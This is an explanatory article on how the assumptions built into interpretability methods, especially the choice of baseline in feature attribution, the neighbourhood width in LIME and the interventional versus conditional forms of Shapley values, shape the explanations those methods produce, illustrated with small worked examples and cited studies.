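# How the assumptions built into interpretability methods shape the explanations they produce

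## What an interpretability method takes for granted

Interpretability methods are used to find out what a neural network represents and how it computes its outputs. They are needed because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Every method assumes something about what there is to find. Scoring the words of a sentence by importance requires an assumption about what it means for a word to be missing, and a search for directions inside a network can only return directions. Part of the explanation may therefore come from the assumptions rather than the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists as principle zero, before five others, that measurements are not neutral and that researchers should ask how much of an interpretation depends on how they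 measured.

### Layers, activations and units

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer takes the list x from the layer before it and computes a new list h = σ(Wx + b). W and b contain numbers learned in training, called weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as "replace every negative number by zero". The list h for one input is the layer's activation, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. If a layer has 768 units, its activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space called activation space.

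Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer adds its result to this list instead of replacing it, so the activation at any depth is the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A representation is the way these activations encode information about inputs, and a feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents. In the simplest case, one unit would track one property, with a large value on the word "blue" and a value near zero on everything else. But many units respond to several properties that seem unrelated, so researchers looked for features in combinations of units. They disagree about what form those combinations take. *Understanding AI from the Inside*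 defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and influences the network's behaviour, without specifying which structure. The formulas in many current methods, however, allow only straight directions.

Most interpretability work uses one of six families of method. Attribution splits a single prediction into contributions, with one score for each part of the input. Most attribution methods compute these scores relative to a chosen reference, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. When the reference is a single input that represents the absence of the features, researchers call it the baseline. In feature visualisation, an optimiser adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen unit, and a person looks at the image to guess what the unit responds to. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations,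 such as whether a word is a noun.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such property in advance. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds activations as sums of a few of them. A latent is a dictionary entry together with a number for how active it is. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats latents as candidate features that still need checking.

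Causal interventions change an activation while the network runs and record what happens to the output. Activation patching, a common version, takes the new value from a run on a different input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) patches a sound-classifying network one module at a time to find which modules are responsible for the answer "vacuum cleaner". The last family of methods produces explanations in words. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 describes what a neuron does and then scores the description.

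### A straight line through a curve

A very small example shows how an assumption turns into a finding. Take three points: (-1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). An analyst wants to know how y depends on x and fits a straight line y = a + bx by least squares, choosing a and b to make the sum of the squared gaps between line and points as small as possible. The mean of x is 0 and the mean of y is 2/3. The slope is the sum of (x - mean x)(y - mean y), divided by the sum of (x - mean x)²:

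b = [(-1)(1/3) + (0)(-2/3) + (1)(1/3)] / 2 = 0

An analyst fits a straight line to data in which y is exactly x². The best line is flat, at y = 2/3, so the analyst reports no relation between x and y. The arithmetic is correct and the data contain no noise. The analyst missed the relation because they considered only straight lines, and the straight line closest to this symmetric curve is flat.

The residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, are 1/3, -2/3 and 1/3. Their squares add up to 2/3, the same as the sum of the squared deviations of y from its mean, so the line explains none of the variation in y. Anyone who looks at the residuals can see that something is wrong with the fit, but three points are too few to determine the right curve.

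Small changes to the set-up give quite different descriptions of the same function. A line fitted at x = 0, 1 and 2 has slope 2, which suggests a strong relation, and leaves the same three residuals as before. A line fitted only at -1 and 1 has slope 0 again, but it fits perfectly, so the residuals show no sign of a problem. Minimising the absolute residuals at the original three points, instead of their squares, gives the line y = 1 with residuals 0, -1 and 0, so the function looks like a constant with one outlier.

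In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared several designs of sparse autoencoder and found that each recovers different concepts, because its formula suits only concepts arranged in a certain way in activation space. They tested this on artificial data, where they knew the concepts in advance, and then on activations from real networks. Switching designs could reveal new concepts or hide ones found earlier.

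### Questions, allowed explanations and a measure of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), first posted in December of that year, offers a common way to write such choices down. (The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The paper treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, good for answering certain questions about it. On this view every method fixes three things:

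- a distribution μ over questions that one could put to the network;
- a set E of allowed explanations;
- a measure of error D, which compares an explanation's answer to a question with the network's true answer.

The score of an explanation e is then its average error L(e), the mean of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) over questions q drawn from μ. The method searches E for the explanation with the lowest score. If even the lowest score is high, no explanation in E describes the network well.

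In the line fit, the questions were "what is y at x?" for x = -1, 0 and 1, the allowed explanations were straight lines, and the error was the squared gap. Moving the points changed μ, and switching from squared to plain gaps changed D. Adding parabolas to E would have brought the error to zero.

For a linear probe, each question is whether an input from some dataset has a given property, based on its activation h. The allowed explanations, E, are rules of the form "yes if w·h + b is positive", each of which cuts activation space in two with a flat boundary. The error is a classification loss, roughly a penalty for wrong labels. Suppose a layer has a single unit with activation -1, 0 or 1, and the property holds at -1 and 1 but not at 0. The activation determines the property completely, but a single cut gets at most two of the three cases right, which is no better than answering "yes" every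 time. The low accuracy here is due to the restriction to E. A probe can also achieve high accuracy using information that the network never uses, because none of the questions in μ is about what the network would do if its activation were different.

In an attribution method, by contrast, the questions are about the network's output for inputs around the one under study, such as versions with some words replaced by the baseline. An allowed explanation is a list of scores, one per input part, whose sum approximates the output relative to the baseline. The error is the gap between that sum and what the network computes. The method therefore assumes a baseline and additive scores before it produces any explanation. A list of separate scores has no entry for an effect that two words produce only together, so the method has to assign that effect to one word or split it between them.

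People who use these methods seldom write down μ, E and D, but they still choose them, usually by picking an existing method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report the choice, so that a reader who sees a short list of allowed explanations can "treat this as an assumption rather than a finding". It does not claim that one choice is right for every purpose. The request seems right, and it changes how one should read many results. If a method can only return directions, then "the network stores sentiment as a direction" is an assumption, and the finding is how well the best direction performed.

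### Bugs, noise and simplifications

Explanations also go wrong for reasons unrelated to assumptions. Brain imaging is an unusually clear example, because one program had both a bug and a false assumption, and its maintainers measured the effect of each. Functional MRI records activity in thousands of small cubes of brain, and analysts look for clusters of neighbouring active cubes. To tell whether a cluster is more than noise, they need to know how large a cluster noise alone would produce. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues reported that the common software packages found false clusters far more often than the intended 5% of the time. The maintainers of one package, AFNI, reran part of the test.

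*FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a bug that made AFNI's cluster-size thresholds slightly too small. The program simulated noise on a grid and smoothed it, but the smoothing treated the empty space outside the grid as zeros. The bug added at most 1 to 2 percentage points of false positives at a strict threshold for single voxels (p = 0.001) and at most about 3 to 5 points at a looser one (p = 0.01).

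AFNI and the other main packages assumed that the similarity between the noise at two places falls off with the distance r between them as a Gaussian curve, exp(-r²/2b²). In real scans it falls quickly at first and then much more slowly, giving the curve a long tail, so noise forms bigger clusters than the formula predicts. Cox and colleagues added a slower exponential term to the curve. This reduced false positives much more than fixing the bug did at the looser threshold, and about as much at the strict one. AFNI's maintainers have a motive to play down its bug, but *Cluster failure revisited*, by the original critics, also names the long tails as a main cause, together with smoothness that varies across the brain.

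The bug made the program do something its programmers did not intend. Checking the code against their intention can find such a fault, and nobody argues for keeping it afterwards. The programmers did intend to use the Gaussian curve, so even a perfect implementation would have had the problem. Finding it required comparing the formula with measured noise.

Interpretability code can also contain bugs. In August 2023 OpenAI added a notice about one to the code for its neuron-description project (reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms). The researchers had run the GPT-2 models with a faster version of GELU, a nonlinear function, instead of the original. The models behaved almost the same, but the activations used to produce the explanations were off. For the smallest model, the error was 0.009 at the median and 0.17 or more in the worst thousandth of cases.

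Sampling noise is the variation in results that comes from looking at a limited number of inputs, and it shrinks as the sample grows. More data does not shrink an error that comes from an assumption. For example, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points of y = x² between -1 and 1 has a slope of zero, which wrongly suggests that y does not depend on x. With a million points, the slope is still zero, and the margin of uncertainty around it is very narrow. Repeating an analysis with new data or a new random seed is worth doing, but it can't detect this kind of error.

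A deliberate simplification is a falsehood that the author knows about, announces and has some reason to think harmless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside transformers, out of its equations "for simplicity". It justifies this on the grounds that, for a fixed input, the step is close to a linear operation with a single scaling factor, which neighbouring weights can mostly absorb. But the factor changes from one input to the next, so a later researcher who forgets this condition and uses the simplified equations to compare two inputs is relying on an assumption rather than a deliberate simplification.

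### When an assumption biases the conclusion

An assumption biases a conclusion when it is false of the network and the report does not reveal it. If the three points had lain on a line, fitting a line would have done no harm. Even with the parabola, it is accurate to say that "the best straight line is flat, and it fits badly". The mistake is to conclude from this that x and y are unrelated. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the same mistake with probes and related methods. People use these methods to claim that a network represents a concept, but the methods estimate only whether a flat boundary separates activations with the concept from activations without it.

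Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers that use causal language about the insides of networks state their assumptions. Such papers assume, for example, that patching a component does not activate a dormant pathway, or that the dictionary recovers the network's own features and not an arbitrary rotation of them. Of ten papers, none had a section setting out these assumptions, six discussed them in part and four did not state them. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen one in the body of a paper. The ten papers are better evidence, but a single coder judged them and Lin and Liu picked them on purpose, so they don't show how common the omission is across the field.

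In the interviews behind *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people mostly read correctly what an explanation showed them. When they wanted to know something it did not cover, they made up their own account of how the method worked and drew conclusions from that. The paper calls such explanations "leaky", meaning that readers need to know details the explanations leave out to interpret them properly.

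Naming the assumption is probably not enough either. Brain-imaging researchers knew about the Gaussian curve and had a standard parameter for its width, but most had not checked the curve against real noise. A useful report would state the assumption and measure how badly it fits, and that measure must come from tests that the assumption could fail. For example, the flat line fits perfectly when the only points are at x = -1 and x = 1, but checking x = 0 shows that it is wrong.

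## Baselines in feature attribution and what counts as an absent input

Measuring how much an input contributed to a prediction requires comparing that prediction with what it would have been without the input. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Employees can be absent, but an image network needs a number for every pixel, so an analyst who wants to remove a pixel has to replace its number with another. Researchers call this the problem of missingness, and they usually take the replacement values from a baseline.

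### Where the baseline enters the formulas

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method draws a straight line from the baseline x' to the actual input x and averages the slope of the output along it. The contribution of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. (The slope at x alone can be close to zero even for an input that matters, hence the averaging.) The baseline enters twice, in the difference at the front and in the choice of line. The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness. As Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out, completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't help anyone choose one.

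The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the payoff when only the players in the set S take part. Add the players one at a time in random order, and give each the average amount by which v changes when they arrive. With n players this works out as

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

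where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. For two players it is simply φ_1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

This formula does not involve a network, so using it for attribution requires deciding what the output is when only some inputs are "present". The simplest rule keeps the actual values for the inputs in S and takes the others from the baseline x', so v(S) = f(x_S, x'_rest). Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this Baseline Shapley. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and people often cite the proof as a reason to trust the scores. But the proof takes v as given, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that different definitions of v give very different scores, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

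Take the function f = x1 × x2 at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. With the baseline (0, 0), the slope with respect to x1 is x2, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. The difference at the front is 2, so x1 gets 3, and a similar sum gives x2 3 as well. The Shapley route leads to the same place. Neither input achieves anything while the other is zero, so whichever arrives second brings the whole 6, and each arrives second half the time. Other baselines give other answers:

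| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods agree on any product of inputs, though not on every function, so the table holds for both. Every row is correct. An x1 of 2 raised the output by 3 compared with 0, and lowered it by 3 compared with 3. It is less clear how often signs flip like this in real networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee with showing that zero and mean baselines can disagree on the sign for most features, but their article reports no such count.

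### Inputs that match the baseline

In the third row, x1 scores zero although the function depends on it as much as before, because the factor (x_i − x'_i) is zero whenever an input equals its baseline value. The Shapley version also gives such an input a score of zero, since swapping a value for an identical one does not change the function's output.

Many people use a black image as the baseline for images, so black pixels always score zero, even when they make up the object. Sturmfels and colleagues ran integrated gradients on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead. Sturmfels and colleagues also describe a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were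 0, they would be dying of it, but an all-zero baseline would give the reading no credit for the model's prediction of danger.

Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any feature whose value equals the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced the method, treats this as part of what a baseline means, since a method should not give credit to missing features. That defence works if the baseline value represents absence. Black often doesn't, because it is a colour that the network can learn from like any other.

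One could try to avoid the problem by using as the baseline the valid image that is farthest from the original at each pixel, so that no pixel matches its baseline. But as Sturmfels and colleagues note, such an image is close to a negative of the original and contains a great deal of information about it, so it no longer represents absence.

### What the usual choices assume

A zero baseline assumes that zero means absence, but whether it does depends on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues take a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and explain its prediction for a man. Being male contributes 0 if the data code male as 0, but −10 if they code male as 1 and the model is adjusted to keep every prediction the same. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that when the data have been standardised, so that every input averages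 zero, the zero baseline is the average case.

The mean baseline gives the same answer under either coding of gender, but it describes a person who is half male and half female, which matches nobody in the data. For photographs, the mean is roughly a uniform grey. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection whose state circles two lobes, with the mean state as baseline. All three variables appear unimportant near the centre of the system. We would expect this from the integrated gradients formula wherever the state is close to the mean, whatever the network has learned. The paper also warns that in high-dimensional systems the mean state may never occur.

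A blurred copy of the input seems a more natural baseline for pictures, because people think of a blurred photograph as missing information. The missing information is fine detail, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes and gets little credit, while edges get a lot. If this baseline suggests that a network relies on edges, it is worth checking the result with a different baseline.

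Random baselines use many references instead of one. Uniform noise treats every pixel value as equally likely. Gaussian noise around the image treats values near the original as more likely, but it still draws each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in real photographs are usually similar. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, avoids these assumptions by drawing whole examples from the training data and averaging the scores. This avoids systematically ignoring pixels of any one colour, but it takes more computation and requires the analyst to choose a distribution instead of a single baseline.

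Averaging over baselines is also different from using an average baseline. If the four baselines in the table are equally likely, the average contributions are 0.5 for x1 and 3 for x2. The average of the four baselines is (1.5, 1), and using that as a single baseline gives contributions of 1 and 3.5. An analyst who reports only the average of 0.5 for x1 hides large effects in opposite directions, because the four contributions are 3, 2, 0 and −3.

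Inpainting fills the removed region with content that a generative model predicts from the surroundings. The result looks realistic, but the method adds a second model that someone has to check. A good inpainter may also restore what was removed, such as a dog's head when the body is still visible.

A counterfactual baseline is a version of the same input that would have received a different answer. In medicine, this can be the same patient's scan without the disease, which is useful because some diseases show up as an absence. For example, manometry of the oesophagus records pressure along the gullet, and in some disorders the normal pressure waves are missing. A zero baseline resembles the disease, so the difference between input and baseline, which multiplies the rest of the attribution formula, vanishes exactly where the doctor should look. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On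 the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore ask for "semantic missingness", which means that the baseline must carry little evidence for the disease, be medically plausible and stay close to the scan under study.

The study used two generative models to produce healthy versions of diseased scans as baselines, then measured how much of the attribution fell outside the region marked as diseased. On manometry recordings, this share dropped from 85% with an all-zero baseline to 72% with the best healthy baseline. It dropped from 65% to 60% on brain scans and from 92% to 85% on chest X-rays, though a simple blurred baseline already lowered the chest X-ray share to 87%.

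Part of this improvement follows from the formula. If the healthy version differs from the scan only inside the diseased region, every pixel outside scores zero whatever the network does. Suppose a network recognised a disease by a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. If the generator left the label unchanged, the label would score zero and the map would look excellent. The network's slopes do contribute to the improvement, since the difference between the scan and its healthy version alone put 87% to 97% of its weight outside the region. But agreement with a doctor's outline is weak evidence about what the network used. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with handwritten digits, adding a small corner patch whose brightness revealed the answer. The network relied heavily on the patch, but a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced the more sensible-looking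 maps.

### Tests that need a baseline of their own

Much of the apparent gap between two attribution methods can come from the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a new path between baseline and input and compares it with ordinary integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images, using DiffID, a score on which higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with a mean image and 0.304 with a blurred one. The new method scored 0.345 with black and 0.314 with blur, so its lead is 0.19 if both methods use black and 0.01 if both use blur. The paper presents these results as evidence that the new method is robust, which is fair.

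Tests of attribution methods also depend on the choice of baseline. A common test, deletion, removes pixels in order of their attribution and measures how fast the network's output falls. The experimenter has to choose what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 images and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on this choice.

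They also proved that this happens in a linear model, so the effect does not require a complex network. If f is a sum of terms w_i × x_i, setting an input to zero removes w_i × x_i, so the best ranking uses that product, which is what integrated gradients with a zero baseline computes. If the test adds random noise to an input, the change depends on w_i and the noise but not on x_i, so the best ranking uses w_i alone, which is the plain gradient. Each test favors the attribution method that matches its way of removing an input. Sturmfels and colleagues, who did not name a best baseline, had seen a sign of this in their tests on 1,000 images, where the blur baseline did especially well when they deleted pixels by blurring them.

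A network's output on a half-blacked-out photograph may fall because the deleted pixels mattered, or because the network was not trained on such photographs. Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement for deleted pixels that removes information and still produces images similar to the training images. None they tested did both, and inpainting did not solve the problem either. Geiger and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested a map that contained only pixels inside the diseased region. Deleting pixels in the map's order did not produce the quick fall in confidence they expected on any of their three data sets. They could not tell whether the network was using information from elsewhere in the image or the replaced pixels were distorting its output.

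### Copies and correlated inputs

The replacement values described so far do not depend on the inputs that are kept. When inputs are related, the missing value can instead be inferred from the remaining ones. Shapley values can be computed either way, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

Let f(x1, x2) = x1, and let x2 be an exact copy of x1 that the function never reads. Both average 0 over the data, and the input is (2, 2). To compute the interventional (or marginal) Shapley value, the analyst fixes the inputs in a set S and draws the others from the data without regard to the fixed ones. Fixing x2 at 2 doesn't change how x1 is drawn, so the average output v({2}) is 0, the same as with no inputs fixed. The attribution is therefore 2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

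To compute the conditional Shapley value, the analyst averages the output over cases that agree with the fixed inputs. If x2 is 2, x1 must also be 2, so v({2}) = 2. Fixing x1 or both inputs also gives 2. Each input therefore gets a credit of ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 1.

The interventional value measures how the output changes when one input is changed and the others are left alone. The conditional value measures how much learning that input changes what one should expect the output to be, which can badly mislead someone checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's gender. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but the conditional method still gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

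A small change to the example makes it harder to choose between interventional and conditional values. If f becomes 101 × x1 − 100 × x2, its output stays the same on every case that can occur, because x2 always equals x1. The conditional scores stay at 1 and 1, but the interventional scores become 202 and −200. The interventional scores describe the formula correctly, but computing them involves running it on inputs such as (2, 0), which never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts a published disagreement on this point. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses, because using conditional ones confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated inputs. Each side seems right about the other's weakness.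 The 202 is informative about what the code does with a number, but it is mostly a distraction when the question is how the model treats real customers.

Conditional values also require an estimate of how the inputs depend on each other. The obvious approach is to average over patients who share the fixed values, but this fails with continuous measurements because hardly any two patients share exactly the same value. Fixing a single input then leaves only the patient under study, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that every input gets the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make sex and body mass index look equally important. Analysts can instead match patients whose values are close, but the scores then depend on the cutoff they choose.

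*Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 article by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes a test of how much correlation between inputs matters in practice. The two staff members generated data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They fitted four kinds of model, ranked the inputs with four popular explanation methods (including SHAP, the best-known Shapley tool), and compared the rankings with the true weights. They repeated this 500 times. Agreement was close to 1 with independent inputs, but typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 with correlated inputs and was negative in some runs. Inputs among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

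The result is a good reason not to read such rankings as facts about the world, but it is weaker evidence about whether the methods describe the models. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, and a fitted model need not use those weights. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) can rely on an unimportant input because it resembles an important one, and an accurate explanation of that forest would score badly in their test. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated inputs and reporting one score per group. This works in the example with the copy, where x1 and x2 together get 2 under either definition and for either function.

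### Whether dependence on the baseline is a defect

Many papers treat baseline dependence as a fault to repair. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls it the most notable practical limitation of integrated gradients and offers a remedy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues instead that the dependence is a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution. Otherwise it is "the correct behaviour", because different baselines correspond to different questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* likewise counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage.

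The running example supports this second view, at least on whether the dependence on the baseline can be removed altogether. Completeness requires the contributions to add up to f(x) − f(x'), which is 6, 5, 6 or −3 depending on the row, so no method that satisfies it could give the same scores in every row. Averaging over many baselines produces a single answer, but only after choosing how to weight them.

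Declaring the baseline is still not enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that zero is "almost always wrong" for images, and declaring it does not change that. The paper must be relying on some further standard, presumably that the baseline should represent what the reader takes "absent" to mean. The network's output on the baseline also matters. Picard and colleagues fed networks images that consisted entirely of replacement values, and for most types the network confidently predicted some class. A reader told that the baseline was a noise image will assume a comparison with nothing, when the comparison may really be with whatever class the network predicts for the noise. Running the network once on the baseline and reporting the output would reveal this and would take little compute.

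Several researchers have tried to find a baseline with a better justification than habit. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the all-zero image. They argue that people implicitly compare a picture with black when they describe it, just as they measure a car's speed relative to the road. They accept that an object detector still reports boxes and class scores for a black image, and propose treating those outputs as the zero point. This makes the comparison well defined, but it doesn't solve the problem of the black whale, and the road analogy fails for data such as gender, where the choice of which category to code as zero is arbitrary.

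Other methods choose a baseline by how the network responds to it. *FRInGe* (2026) cites an argument that "no information" should mean maximum entropy, an output in which the network considers all classes equally likely. Picard and colleagues optimise an image until the activations in the network's next-to-last layer are all zero. Izzo and colleagues look for an input on the decision boundary, such as one to which a credit model gives exactly a 50% chance of default. The scores then explain why a customer fell on one side of that boundary, which is often what the customer wants to know.

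Several baselines can give the same neutral output, though. Suppose the threshold for f = x1 × x2 is 4, so that the input (2, 3) exceeds it by 2. The points (2, 2), (4/3, 3) and (1, 4) all lie exactly on the threshold. As baselines, they give x1 and x2 contributions of 0 and 2, 2 and 0, and 3.5 and −1.5, respectively. To choose among such points, Izzo and colleagues add a condition they call fairness. Roughly, every input must sit at the same percentile of its own distribution, counted from the other end for inputs that lower the output. The condition is reasonable, but it is one more assumption, and it largely determines how the credit is divided. In their tests, baselines sampled from the data did best at picking out important inputs on artificial data, while the neutral baseline did best on credit-card defaults. The computation needed to find a neutral baseline also grows exponentially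 with the number of hidden layers, which makes the method impractical for large networks.

All these proposals define absence relative to a purpose, such as a lending threshold or a healthy patient. When the purpose is clear, the choice of baseline is much less arbitrary than the defect view suggests. An analyst can repeat the attribution with every baseline a user might reasonably accept if the purpose is unclear, and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. In the table, the claim that x1 raised the output fails at (3, 3). The claim that x2 did not lower the output holds in all four rows, but it would fail at (1, 4), so someone still has to decide whether 4 is a reasonable value for x2.

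## How attribution rules divide credit among inputs

Two analysts who agree on a baseline can still get different scores for the same prediction, because they also have to decide how far from the actual input to look and how to treat an effect that several inputs produce together.

### Slopes at a single point

The simplest attribution rule scores each input by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that input. For an image, this gives one score per pixel, which researchers display as a saliency map. The gradient only measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates this problem with the function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there, which researchers call saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0,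 even though going from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope between a baseline and the input, then multiplies by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1.

The zero violates the 2017 paper's requirement that a feature get a non-zero score whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and get different predictions. A doctor asking why a patient's risk is high needs the score of 1 that meets this requirement. But zero is the right answer to whether a slightly lower x would change the prediction, which is what a patient needs to know when considering whether a small improvement would lower their risk.

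### LIME and the width of a neighbourhood

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats a text as a set of words, or an image as a set of patches, and removes random subsets. It runs the model on each altered version and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Versions closer to the original count more in the fit, with weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width that someone has to choose.

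The width of the neighborhood used to fit a local linear explanation can determine the sign of a score. For example, if a line is fitted by least squares to f = x³ − 3x, with equal weight on all points within a distance w of x = 0, its slope is 3w²/5 − 3. The slope is −2.4 for w = 1 and +2.4 for w = 3. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) found that one coefficient changed sign as the width varied, in explanations of a model trained on wine data. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) reports clearly different explanations of one wine at three widths. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, presumably because almost none of the sampled points were close enough to count.

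LIME's default kernel widths can give substantial weight to samples far from the original input. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the weighting formula in LIME's software, with σ² = 0.25 for images and 25 for language. An image with every patch removed therefore gets about 2% of the original's weight, while a text with every word removed gets 96%. For tables of numbers, the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg give implies that a sample unlike the original on every feature still gets about half the weight. They nevertheless consider this default satisfactory because the coefficients behave erratically at small widths. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of width as still under discussion.

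The tabular version of LIME cuts each feature into ranges, four by default, and scores the effect of a value being in its range. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the same linear model twice and found that going from four ranges to five pushed every coefficient close to zero. They showed that for a linear model, the coefficient is the feature's weight times the difference between the average value in the range containing the value and the mean of the averages in the other ranges. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, has weight 1 and equals 1 in the case being explained. With four ranges, the value falls between 0 and 5, and the coefficient is about 3.3. With five, it falls in the middle range, between −2 and 2, and the coefficient is 0. A reader would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the feature, because the 0 only means that being in the middle range makes no difference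 compared with the average of the other ranges.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be so nonlinear, even near the input, that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggested estimating how well the linear model fits and showing users the result. They also described a failure that changing the neighborhood width can't fix. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of important patches can't explain the label.

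### Effects that inputs produce together

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network and report its coefficients. They differ in the neighbourhood where the linear model should match the network, and in whether the loss penalises differences in output or in slope. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the methods share the allowed explanations E but differ in the questions μ and the error D.

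The table applies seven of the eight methods to two functions at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of zero where the method needs one. It omits C-LIME, which uses the same neighbourhood as SmoothGrad but matches outputs instead of gradients. Both functions equal 6 at this input, but only the product contains an interaction.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches | Scores for x1 × x2 | Scores for 1.5 × x1 + x2 |
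|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise around the input | Slope | 3, 2 | 1.5, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | Slope | 3, 2 | 1.5, 1 |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by just under 1 | Slope | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by anything from 0 to 1 | Slope | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Occlusion | One input at a time set to zero | Output | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
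| LIME | Random subsets set to zero, nearer ones weighted more | Output | From 6, 6 (narrow) to 3, 3 (wide) | 3, 3 |
| KernelSHAP | Random subsets set to zero, with Shapley weights | Output | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, give the product and the sum the same scores. A reader therefore can't tell from the scores that removing x1 lowers the product from 6 to 0 but lowers the sum by only 3. Occlusion shows this difference, but its scores for the product add up to 12, twice the output, because it credits the full joint effect to each input.

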